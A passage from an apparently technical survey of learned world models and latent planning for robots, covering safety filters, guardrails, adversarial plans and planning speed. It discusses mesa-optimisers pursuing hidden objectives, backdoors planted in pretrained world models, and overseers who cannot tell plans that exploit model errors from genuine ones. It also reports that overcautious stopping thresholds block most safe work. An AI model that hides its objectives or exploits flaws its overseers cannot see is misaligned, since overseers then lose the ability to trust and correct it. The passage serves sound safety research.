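Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every variable up to order and sign if the starting state is correct up to a rotation, different effects on a pixel don't cancel out, and no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels. On raw pixels, the last condition looks less mild than they say, because their definition counts every pixel that a variable *can* affect. Illumination and camera gain both affect the whole image, and a cup and a knife that can each lie anywhere on the table also share a set of pixels. The practical version of the method uses small neighbourhoods of similar situations, where the cup and knife do affect different pixels, so it may work where the theorem doesn't apply. In simulated and rendered scenes, it performed nearly as well as a method with access to the true labels. Nobody has yet tried it on a physical robot.

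Actions can also separate the variables. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) assumes that different actions change the movement of different variables in sufficiently different ways. Its theorem requires $2d+1$ such actions for $d$ variables, so a state of ten variables needs 21. The theorem drops the Gaussian assumption and recovers each variable up to order and a one-dimensional rescaling, so a latent number might rise with the robot's position without being proportional to it.

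In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, a decoder could reconstruct 98.9% of the variation in the true state from an ordinary JEPA-style model's latent state. The match between individual latent numbers and individual true variables was only 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the latent state contained nearly all the information about the true state but couldn't be read number by number. Their own method produced consistently better matches, and in artificial worlds the match rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty.

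Even perfect separation leaves the numbers unlabeled. Someone still has to find out which number represents the cup by moving the cup and watching which number changes, but this is far easier than interpreting 384 mixtures.

### Facts the sensors don't reveal

All four results hold only if the images determine the complete state. Zhang, Liu and their colleagues assume this explicitly, and the LeJEPA theorem also depends on it, because no encoder can tell apart two situations that produce the same image. When Liu and colleagues removed more and more of the observed data in an artificial world, their match score fell from 0.96 to 0.53.

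This assumption is often false for safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must not get hotter than 72°C, but a colour camera can hardly show its temperature. A safety filter, trained inside the world model, was supposed to take over and lift the pan in time. The table compares three versions over 20 trials each. Its last column gives the brightness of the wax in a thermal image when the filter took over, with the limit at 0.75.

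| Input while working | Images the model learned to predict | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan (%) | Thermal brightness at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour | Colour and thermal | 100 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 100 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

In the middle row, the model learned from a thermal camera, used only during training, that lifting the pan cools the wax, so the filter could choose the right action. But the filter still had no temperature reading after training, so it took over early and at erratic moments.

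A standard accuracy test might have missed the problem. A simple classifier was 87% accurate at detecting from the colour images whether the wax was too hot, but most of the test cases were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, accuracy was 63%. They estimated that the colour images supplied 22% of the information needed to tell whether the wax was too hot, and the thermal images 80%.

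In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill only once it had happened. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of failure. A model with an added touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then made both systems more cautious by setting their stopping thresholds to let through about 12% of spills. In the new trials, both poured from the full bottle 14% of the time. With the empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the robot with the touch sensor went ahead in 60% of trials and the one without it in 18%. Extra caution can make up for a missing sensor, but it also stops the robot from doing most of the safe work.

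An engineer who defines a state by hand can include a variable for temperature even if no sensor measures it, and then track how uncertain its value is. A learned state may not represent temperature, and an overseer reading that state would see nothing to indicate that it is missing.

### LeCun's guardrails

The best-known argument that planning over a learned model makes agents safe comes from Yann LeCun. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He sketched an agent that searches over a world model and adds up two kinds of cost. A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which he describes as immutable, are meant to ensure safety.

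The guardrails apply to every predicted state along the way, not just the last. With $G_j$ for the guardrails and $\hat s_k$ for the predicted states, the agent solves something like

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_H) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{H}\sum_j G_j(\hat s_k)$$

LeCun notes that this is model-predictive control. He adds a hierarchy with guardrails at both levels. For example, the higher level plans a trip from New York to Paris, and the lower level plans the walk to the taxi. When the future is uncertain, the agent can plan for the worst case.

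In his view, language models behave properly only insofar as they imitate their training data. An objective-driven agent, by contrast, checks each plan it considers against its guardrails as it works, including plans for situations that never occurred in training. A new guardrail against driving through aisle B takes effect at the next decision without any retraining, an advantage that a direct policy lacks.

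Whether a guardrail stops the agent depends on how it enters the total cost. If a shortcut through aisle B lowers the task cost by 5 and the guardrail adds a penalty of 3, the agent takes the shortcut. A designer can make the penalty very large or forbid such plans outright, but then needs a fallback for when every plan is forbidden.

The more serious objection is that $G_j$ is a function of a learned state. To enforce "keep one metre away from people", the agent needs a formula that takes 384 unlabelled numbers and returns a cost. The planning theorem doesn't help, because it covers costs that stay the same under rotation, and a rule about people singles out particular directions in the latent space. So in practice somebody trains a classifier on labelled examples, as Kim and colleagues did for hot wax and spilt rice. The guardrail is then also learned, with the errors that training brings,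 and only the place where its output enters the sum is "by design".

An immutable guardrail can also fail when the world model changes. Take the rule $(u+v)/\sqrt2 \le 0.8$, which correctly limits the robot's position in the earlier example. Suppose engineers retrain the world model and the new encoder returns $p$ and $q$ without any rotation. The unchanged rule now limits the sum of the robot's and the box's positions, and it lets the robot drive to 0.9 when the box is at −0.8. LeCun wants the agent to adjust its world model whenever events contradict its predictions, so guardrails over latent states would need new tests after every adjustment.

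Some guardrails don't need the latent state, since limits on speed, force or reach can refer directly to the motor commands. Testing a classifier for one hazard is also a much smaller task than testing everything an agent might do. And if something like the identifiability theorems held in practice, guardrails could be simple weighted sums, which engineers could refit from a few hundred labelled situations after each change to the model. LeCun co-authored the first of those theorems, so he is working on this problem himself. So far, though, the theorems cover idealised worlds, and the Reacher recordings show how quickly the guarantee weakens outside them. No guardrail can use temperature readings from a robot that has no thermometer.

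### Search inside a module

Besides hidden facts about the world, a learned module might contain a search process of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training on varied tasks may select a network that itself searches through options and ranks them by an internal objective, because a compact search procedure can replace a huge number of memorised responses. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Training selects it for its results, so its internal objective only has to agree with the designers' objective on the training data. On other data, it could competently pursue a different objective.

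They also suggest that search built into the architecture, such as AlphaZero's tree search, may reduce the benefit of also learning to search. This favours planning bottlenecks, but a world model might still learn to search because doing so could improve its predictions. For example, to predict where a person will walk, an accurate model might work out where the person wants to go and look for a route.

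The best evidence that networks can learn to plan without any component built for it comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a small recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in tree search or separate world model. Certain groups of numbers inside the network, laid out like the board, record the direction in which it will later push a box from each square. The connections between these groups extend a path step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can form.

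So a network can contain a plan, a partial model of how moves change the board, and a crude form of backtracking, all without a module called "planner". The labels on an architecture diagram are therefore weak evidence of what each module computes. But the Sokoban network is a policy, and it searches to do the task it was trained on. It is not evidence that a planning agent's world model would develop its own goals, let alone shape its predictions to steer the planner. There is a plausible argument for that, but it remains a conjecture. If it is true, a planning bottleneck offers limited protection, because every action would still go through the plan, but the plan would be based on distorted predictions.

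A supplier can also deliberately distort a pretrained world model by planting unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in simulation.

### Interpreting the world model first

If the world model is the part of the system that is hard to understand, perhaps researchers should start there. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, made this case in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). Understanding everything in an advanced system, including its habits, goals and passing thoughts, may be too hard. He argues that understanding its world model is easier and would be enough for several approaches to alignment.

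His main reason is that many parts of a capable system have to use the same knowledge. Routines for grasping and navigation both need the box's location, which puts pressure on the system to store it in one place and in a consistent format. Somebody who worked out the format could then read the whole model, rather than decipher it fact by fact. He also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners in the same world arrive at much the same concepts. If it is right, people would recognise many of the model's concepts.

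The identifiability theorems give Ruthenis's argument some support, since under their assumptions every optimally trained encoder finds the same variables up to a rotation, which is literally a consistent format. MuZero is some evidence against it, because its model works for planning even though its training doesn't require recognisable concepts. Neither case tests the argument properly, because Ruthenis is talking about far more general systems, which would need their knowledge for many purposes at once.

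With an interpreted world model, engineers could also discard the old policy and train a new one that receives only the model variables that people understand, not camera images. This would put the bottleneck on the policy's input. If the model represents boxes, shelves and people, the new policy can respond to those, but a secret instruction on a sign can't affect it unless the model has a variable for what signs say.

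The policy could remain a network that nobody can read, so an overseer would know what an action can depend on but not why the robot chose it. The leakage found in concept bottleneck models would be a danger here too, because a new policy trained on the computed value of "distance to the nearest person" could learn to use any other information encoded in its decimals. If the understood model has no variable for the temperature of the wax, the policy can't take it into account and will leave the pan on the hotplate.

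## Plans that exploit the world model's errors

A plan can get a low predicted cost because it really leads to the goal, or because the world model underestimates its cost. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write this as

$$c_{\text{predicted}}(a) = c_{\text{true}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

where $\epsilon(a)$ is the model's error for the action sequence $a$. Suppose the cost is the number of metres left between the warehouse robot and the loading dock.

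| Plan | When the search finds it | True cost | Model error | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | Early | 1.6 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| C | Early | 3.0 | +0.4 | 3.4 |
| D | Later | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| E | Later | 6.0 | −5.5 | 0.5 |

A short search returns plan A, which is good. A longer search finds D, which is slightly better, but also E, where the model perhaps predicts that the robot will pass through a shelf. The planner picks E, and the robot ends up six metres from the dock. E is an *adversarial plan*, one that the world model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when the robot executes it. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them. An ordinary search can produce an adversarial plan without anyone intending it.

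The plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to look better than it is, an effect decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. If $N$ candidates have nearly the same true cost and independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the model underestimates the chosen plan's cost by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. That is $3.4\sigma$ for 300 candidates and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000, so the underestimate grows only slowly as more candidates are sampled from a fixed distribution. But the cross-entropy method (CEM) samples each new round near the best-scoring plans from the last one. If some of those plans scored well because of an error, the next round will contain more plans that share it.

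### When a longer search gives worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens in world models that other researchers had released. Their main example is DINO-WM on Wall, a task where an agent has to get from one room to another through the only door. They also tested LeWM, a JEPA model, on a similar task called TwoRoom and on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. They used 148 problems for Wall and 200 for each of the others. CEM sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations and refitted its distribution to the best 30. After every iteration, the team executed the current plan from the same starting position and compared the predicted cost with the cost of the image that the simulator reached.

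On Wall, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations. It then fell to 0.39 by iteration 30 and 0.28 by iteration 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The success rate declined much less on Cube (from 0.68 to 0.64) and TwoRoom (from 0.80 to 0.77).

CEM found a successful plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 Wall problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122. Tian and colleagues call this share, 52%, the planner's *adversarial rate*. The rate probably overstates the problem a little, since a planner that gets 30 attempts at a borderline problem may solve it once by luck. But luck can't explain why the failing plan had the lower predicted cost on all 61 Wall problems where they could compare it with a successful one.

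They also executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, on average. By iteration 20 this had fallen to 44%, so the search was then selecting mostly for model error.

The table covers all thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner that the team tested. The last column is for the round-trip check, a repair explained in the next sections.

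| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate (%) | Success of the final plan | Success with the round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
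| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 8 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Seven of the planners lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. So adversarial plans are common with some models and tasks and rare with others, and the search method alone doesn't determine how common they are.

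### What an overseer sees

An overseer who looks at an adversarial plan sees a prediction in which everything goes well. Tian and colleagues tested whether any simple score could separate adversarial plans from successful ones, using problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. The table gives each score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

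| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest single action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range of the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the predicted future, and they barely beat chance. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be. A decoded picture of that state would probably look convincing, because the search selects plans whose predicted final state resembles the goal.

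Inspecting the motor commands helps a little more on Wall, where many adversarial plans use unusually large actions. But clipping every action to the range of the training data only lowered the adversarial rate there from 52% to 37%. On Cube the rate stayed at 16% because the plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, and a limit on speed or force would miss such plans.

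Jia and colleagues found the same problem on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. DINO-WM's cost function separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when they applied it to images of the states the arm actually reached, but 0.54 when they applied it to the model's predictions of those images. The cost function was sound, but the optimiser had found actions whose results the model predicted wrongly. In one case, the model predicted that the arm would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

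### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. Tian and colleagues trained a small inverse dynamics model on recorded images. During planning, this model infers which actions would have produced the predicted states. If the plan specifies a movement of ten units but the predicted states look like a movement of five, the plan gets a penalty.

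The world models in the study predict one state for every block of five actions, so the inverse model can't recover the individual actions. On Wall, a plan has 25 actions of two numbers each, or 50 numbers in total. The world model predicts five transitions, and each determines only the sum of its five actions, which is two numbers. The predicted states therefore fix 10 of the 50 numbers and leave the other 40 undetermined, and a bigger network can't solve this. On TwoRoom, a network that predicted the sums explained 96% of their variation, but one that predicted single actions did no better than always guessing the average.

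Here is why this matters for the penalty. Take one coordinate of a block with the planned actions 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. They add up to 5. A network that sees only the two states can do no better than to guess 1 for each action, and its squared error is $4+0+0+1+1=6$, although nothing is wrong with the plan. A comparison of the sums gives an error of 0. For a block of $k$ actions $a$ and the network's guesses $g$, the total error splits into

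$$\lVert g-a\rVert^2 = \tfrac1k\,\lVert s(g)-s(a)\rVert^2 + \lVert g^{\perp}-a^{\perp}\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the sum of the block and $\perp$ marks what remains of each action after subtracting the block's average. The check keeps only the first part. With $g_\phi$ for the network that predicts block sums, $a_t$ for the planned block and $\hat z_t$ for the predicted states, the penalty over $H$ blocks is

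$$r(a) = \frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g_\phi(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\rVert^2$$

The planner adds $r$ to the predicted cost, with a weight that the team chose on about 50 separate problems per task.

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from a predicted future. The blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (5, −5, 5, −5, 5) have the same sum. If the next state depends only on that sum, both lead to the same predicted picture and get the same penalty, even though the second block makes the robot swing back and forth. An overseer has to look at the commands to notice the swinging.

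### How well the repair works

With the check, CEM's success rate on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. The check increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1% and required no change to the world model. Stopping CEM at its best iteration gave a success rate of only 0.56. Penalising plans on which five versions of the world model disagreed gave 0.61, and a penalty on single actions, the target used by an earlier method called ACID, gave 0.64.

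The check only has to penalise bad candidates more than good ones for the same problem, so it doesn't have to recognise an adversarial plan in isolation. If the model scores an adversarial plan 0.2 better than a genuine one, the check corrects the choice once the adversarial plan's weighted penalty is more than 0.2 larger. This makes the check useful in a planner, but Tian and colleagues don't show that an overseer could use it to flag a single adversarial plan without comparing it to others.

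Success fell for five of the six planners with low adversarial rates when the team added the check. Most of the drops were small, but on Push-T with JEPA-WM, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Designers should therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding the check, which requires about 50 problems and an environment where failed plans do no harm.

The search can also exploit flaws in the check, because the penalty is now part of what it minimises. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. On Cube it rose slightly, so the effect isn't general, but a penalty may work less well when the search runs for more iterations.

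### A mistake in the training data

The failures on Wall came from a mismatch in the released training data. DINO-WM learns from images and from stored positions of the agent. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so its position predictions underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. The adversarial plans exploited this by using actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because that data contained the same mismatch.

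When the team fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell to 5%, without any check. The same fine-tuning on the original positions hardly helped. So the study's most dramatic result comes largely from a fixable data error, and it would be wrong to expect a 52% adversarial rate from learned world models in general. The rates of 16 and 17% on Cube may be more typical of a model without such a fault, though Reacher's 47% still has no published explanation.

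Other tests on Wall support this reading. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a version of DINO-WM that another group had trained. With the same search budget, a single plan succeeded in 65% of episodes. A much smaller search succeeded in only 16%, so more search helped that version a great deal.

Jia and colleagues found that most of their failures on Wall came from too little search. They scripted a path through the door for each of 64 problems and had DINO-WM score it. In 19 of CEM's 25 failures, the scripted path had a lower predicted cost than any plan in CEM's last round, so CEM would have chosen that path if it had found it. The failing plans could still be adversarial, because a plan can have a misleadingly low predicted cost even when the search missed a plan with a lower one.

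On Metaworld they found the opposite. In all 67 of DINO-WM's failures, the search had tried a plan that the model rated at least as highly as a known solution. A search with four times as many candidates lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 problems, but the number of successes went from 45 to 43. (With JEPA-WM it went from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

A more controlled test kept Push-T and the planner the same but stored the model's numbers with less and less precision. With full precision, the model had misjudged a plan in 22% of DINO-WM's failures, and the rest were failures of search. The share rose to 80% with 6 bits per number and 100% with 3 bits. The sample was only 32 problems, but since nothing else had changed, the larger model errors must have caused the shift.

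### Staying close to the data

One remedy is to keep the search near the training data, as MuZero's policy prior tends to do. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that samples candidates around the action its trained policy would have taken, with variations that resemble those in recorded data. It reports that this reduces exploitation of the model's errors but does not eliminate it. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, add a second test of where the plan ends, using a decoder that predicts a description of the final physical state. The decoder is also a learned network, so it can have its own errors.

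Jia and colleagues went further and removed the world model from the decision. For each of 168 new Metaworld problems, they retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end best matched the arm's present and desired positions. Executing the average of these sequences solved 127 problems, while using a world model to choose the best of the 30 solved at most 87. On Wall, averaging succeeded only 3 times out of 64, because the recorded paths pass through the door at different times. Much of the advantage on Metaworld came from putting the hand in the right final position, which the retrieval step had already used to select the sequences. An agent built this way has a plan that hasn't been optimised against a model, but it can do only roughly what the recordings show.

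### Training on the planner's own mistakes

Another approach is to correct the model where the planner exploits it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this with DINO-WM. The planner starts from random actions and repeatedly changes all of them in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. This is much faster than CEM, but errors in the model also directly affect how the actions change.

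In *online world modelling*, the planner makes a plan, a simulator executes it, and the model trains on the actual results. In *adversarial world modelling*, the training program uses existing recordings and doesn't run the simulator. It shifts each recorded action and latent state slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway. This target is not strictly correct, since a different action has a different result, but training on it makes the predictions smoother, so that a tiny change to an action can no longer produce a large drop in predicted cost.

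| Task | Replanning | Original model (% success) | Online (% success) | Adversarial (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | No | 54 | 52 | 82 |
| PointMaze | No | 24 | 14 | 70 |
| Wall | No | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Push-T | Yes | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| PointMaze | Yes | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| Wall | Yes | 80 | 80 | 94 |

Adversarial training helped on every task, but online training clearly helped only on PointMaze with replanning. This is surprising because online training targets the plans that exploit the model's errors. On Push-T, the original model predicted the results of planned actions less accurately than those of recorded ones, and both methods removed this gap. Yet online training did not make a single plan more likely to succeed. The planner may search the retrained model and find whatever errors remain, even if the average error is small.

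CEM's results on Wall are consistent with the recorded data containing wrong positions. Parthasarathy and colleagues could not reproduce the 74% success rate that the DINO-WM paper reports for a single plan. They got 32%, close to the 39% that Tian and colleagues measured. Online training, which uses positions from the simulator, raised the success rate to 54%, whereas adversarial training, which reuses the recorded data, left it at 30%. Each figure comes from about 50 problems, so the difference could partly be chance, but adversarial training should not be able to correct a mistake in the data it reuses.

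*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) recommends a loop like the online one for planners that are themselves neural networks. The loop collects the planner's failures in the real environment, mixes them into the training data, and retrains the world model and then the planner. On a physical robot, each correction requires a real failure. The same is true of AdaJEPA, the system by Wang and colleagues that updates its world model after each executed block of actions. AdaJEPA starts every episode from the same pretrained model, so an error it corrected in one episode returns at the start of the next.

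### What replanning hides

Most published success rates come from agents that replan, which makes up for many bad plans. In Zhang and Li's tests with JEPA-WM, a single plan succeeded in 77% of episodes on PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze, and replanning raised this to 91%. In the round-trip study, CEM on Wall reached 88% by its second plan, almost the same as its 89% with the check. The standard procedure for that test also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. On Cube, where a bad first plan may drop the cube in an awkward place, replanning helped less, and the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

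A high success rate with replanning is therefore weak evidence that the model picks good plans. Zhang and Li executed every candidate from the last round of CEM's search on PointMaze. At least one candidate reached the goal in 92% of episodes. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost reached it in 76%, and a randomly chosen one in 77%. At the end of a long search, the candidates are similar, and the remaining differences in their predicted costs are mostly noise.

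Replanning also works only if the first block of actions in a bad plan does no lasting harm. An agent on the wrong side of a simulated wall can turn around and look for the door. But a warehouse robot whose model wrongly predicts a free path through a shelf will hit the shelf before it gets another camera image and can replan.

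## What the constraint costs in speed and task success

A robot could limit the harm from a bad plan by replanning after every small movement, but each new plan takes time to compute. A planning bottleneck can also make an agent fail at tasks that a less constrained agent completes, or leave it unable to reach goals many steps away. Evaluations need to measure computing time, task success and reach separately, because a planner that does well on one may do badly on another.

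### Sixteen seconds per movement

Planning one action with V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot world model in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), takes 16 seconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card. CEM samples 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, and the planner scores each by how close the predicted latent state comes to that of a goal picture. An action is a list of seven numbers, three for moving the hand, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing the gripper. The model combines an encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video with a predictor of about 300 million parameters, trained afterwards on 62 hours of robot arm recordings.

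The team ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to the robot. It took four minutes per action, even though CEM sampled only 80 candidates per round. Dividing the times by the number of candidates gives 2 milliseconds per prediction with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 milliseconds with Cosmos. An attempt to pick up an object and put it elsewhere takes 18 actions, so planning alone would take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

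The team also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a direct policy from 2024 that they fine-tuned on the same collection of recordings. The table averages ten trials in each of two laboratories, neither of which appears in the training data.

| Task | Octo, acting directly (% success) | V-JEPA 2-AC, planning (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
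| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

The planner was slow but much more successful. Cosmos was even slower and did worse than the planner. In the laboratory where the team tested it, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials, grasped the box in 20%, and never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task.

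This comparison includes only one direct policy, and newer ones are much stronger, so it doesn't show that planning beats direct policies in general. The experimenters also gave the planner two intermediate pictures for the pick-and-place tasks, one of the hand gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. They did the long-range planning when they chose these pictures, because the planner looked only one action ahead. One action moves the hand at most about 13 centimetres, so an overseer who inspects one of these plans sees a single short movement.

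Assran and colleagues suggest saving time with more hardware, a smaller search, gradient-based planning, or a policy that gives the search a good starting point. The planners from 2026 that start from a learned policy's suggestions already search much less, but the policy determines more of the plan. Hegde and colleagues' planner predicts 960 latent states per decision, compared with 8,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC, so it probably plans much faster, although planning time also depends on the size of the predictor and the hardware.

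Generating video is still slow. CueNav needs about four seconds of computing for a second and a half of driving. A network that produces no visual output can compute a block of actions in a fifth of a second. This difference has led to a dispute over whether robots need to predict the future while they act.

### Prediction in training and prediction at run time

The dispute concerns *world action models*, networks that learn to predict future video as well as actions. Most start from a pretrained video generator, which turns random noise into a clear picture in several passes, a process called denoising. Each pass runs a large network over many image patches, so denoising takes up most of the robot's computing time.

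*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps video prediction in training but removes it at run time. During training, one part of the network learns to predict video and another learns to predict actions, but the action part has no access to the future frames. At run time, the video part processes only the current image, once, and the action part uses the resulting features. The team compared this design with three others built from the same video generator, on RoboTwin's two-armed tasks and on LIBERO.

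| Design | RoboTwin (% success) | LIBERO (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM: predicts video only in training | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Never learns to predict video | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Learning to predict video clearly helped, but generating video at run time made almost no difference on average. Fast-WAM, which skips that generation, computed 32 actions in 190 milliseconds, while the design that generates video first took 810. When a physical robot folded towels, the design without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. The design that generates video first had the highest success rate of the four, but Fast-WAM finished faster.

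The averages hide large differences between tasks: generating video first helps on some and hurts on others. On RoboTwin, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully about 94% of the time, compared with 54% for the design that generates video first. Fast-WAM moved the stapler onto a pad in 71% of attempts, compared with 87% for the other design.

All these tests used tasks the networks had trained on. Even the "randomised" RoboTwin scenes resembled the training data, which included 25,000 demonstrations in such scenes. Zhou, Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (September 2026). They kept the video generator, training data and training budget the same, and varied only whether the action part could read the future frames.

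| Test | With run-time prediction (% success) | Without it (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| Familiar tasks with changed cameras, lighting, wording and so on | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| Familiar tasks after 10 demonstrations each, instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, after training on videos of them without actions | 69.9 | 5.9 |

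The first row matches the result in *Fast-WAM*, and the others show gaps that its comparison missed. The gap is largest in the last row, where the team withheld one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks from action training but showed the video part recordings of those tasks. Run-time prediction lets the action part read the video part's predictions and turn them into motion. The recordings barely helped without it because the action part had no access to those predictions.

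*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with its own versions of the two designs. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, run-time prediction raised success from 76.3% to 78.8% with all the training data and from 56.0% to 64.1% with a tenth of it. In changed surroundings, it raised success from 60.0% to 70.4%. Two groups have now found that run-time prediction helps most when conditions are unfamiliar or demonstrations are scarce.

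### The useful part of a prediction is not the picture

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the video the robot needs by stopping the denoising early in the network with run-time prediction, without retraining it. After one of the ten passes, the future frames are still pure noise. Yet on one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass gave success rates 8 to 90 points higher than the design without run-time prediction, depending on the test. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

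The robot's improvement apparently comes from the internal features that the video part computes as it begins to predict. Feeding the video part zeros instead of noise removed most of the benefit, presumably because it was trained with noise, never zeros, in that position. Simple-WAM, which was built on this finding, makes one pass over noise and never produces a video. In changed surroundings it succeeded in 79.5% of attempts, 12 percentage points more than the design that completes the video. It took 74.7 milliseconds to produce a block of actions, compared with 286.9 for the design that completes the video and 62.0 for the design without run-time prediction.

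Completing the video takes about 212 milliseconds longer per block of actions and gives the robot little or no extra skill. The value of watching the predicted future for oversight would therefore have to justify the delay.

The controlled comparison is limited to networks that use the same five-billion-parameter video generator and had no large-scale training on robot data. The direct policy π0.5, which had such training, scored 84.4% in changed surroundings without predicting any video, more than Simple-WAM. It also outperformed every version of Fast-WAM at folding towels. A large amount of robot data can apparently provide much of the robustness that video prediction does, although π0.5 solved only 9.4% of the unfamiliar LIBERO tasks.

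None of these designs is a planning bottleneck, because the action part always receives the current image as well as the prediction. The experiments therefore measure the benefits and drawbacks of predicting the future, but not how much worse a robot would perform if its actions depended on the prediction alone.

### Choosing between predicted futures

A robot can also use predictions to choose between actions it has already generated. It samples several blocks of actions, each with a predicted picture of the result, and executes the block with the best picture. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Cosmos Policy, a network that produces actions and predicted images together.

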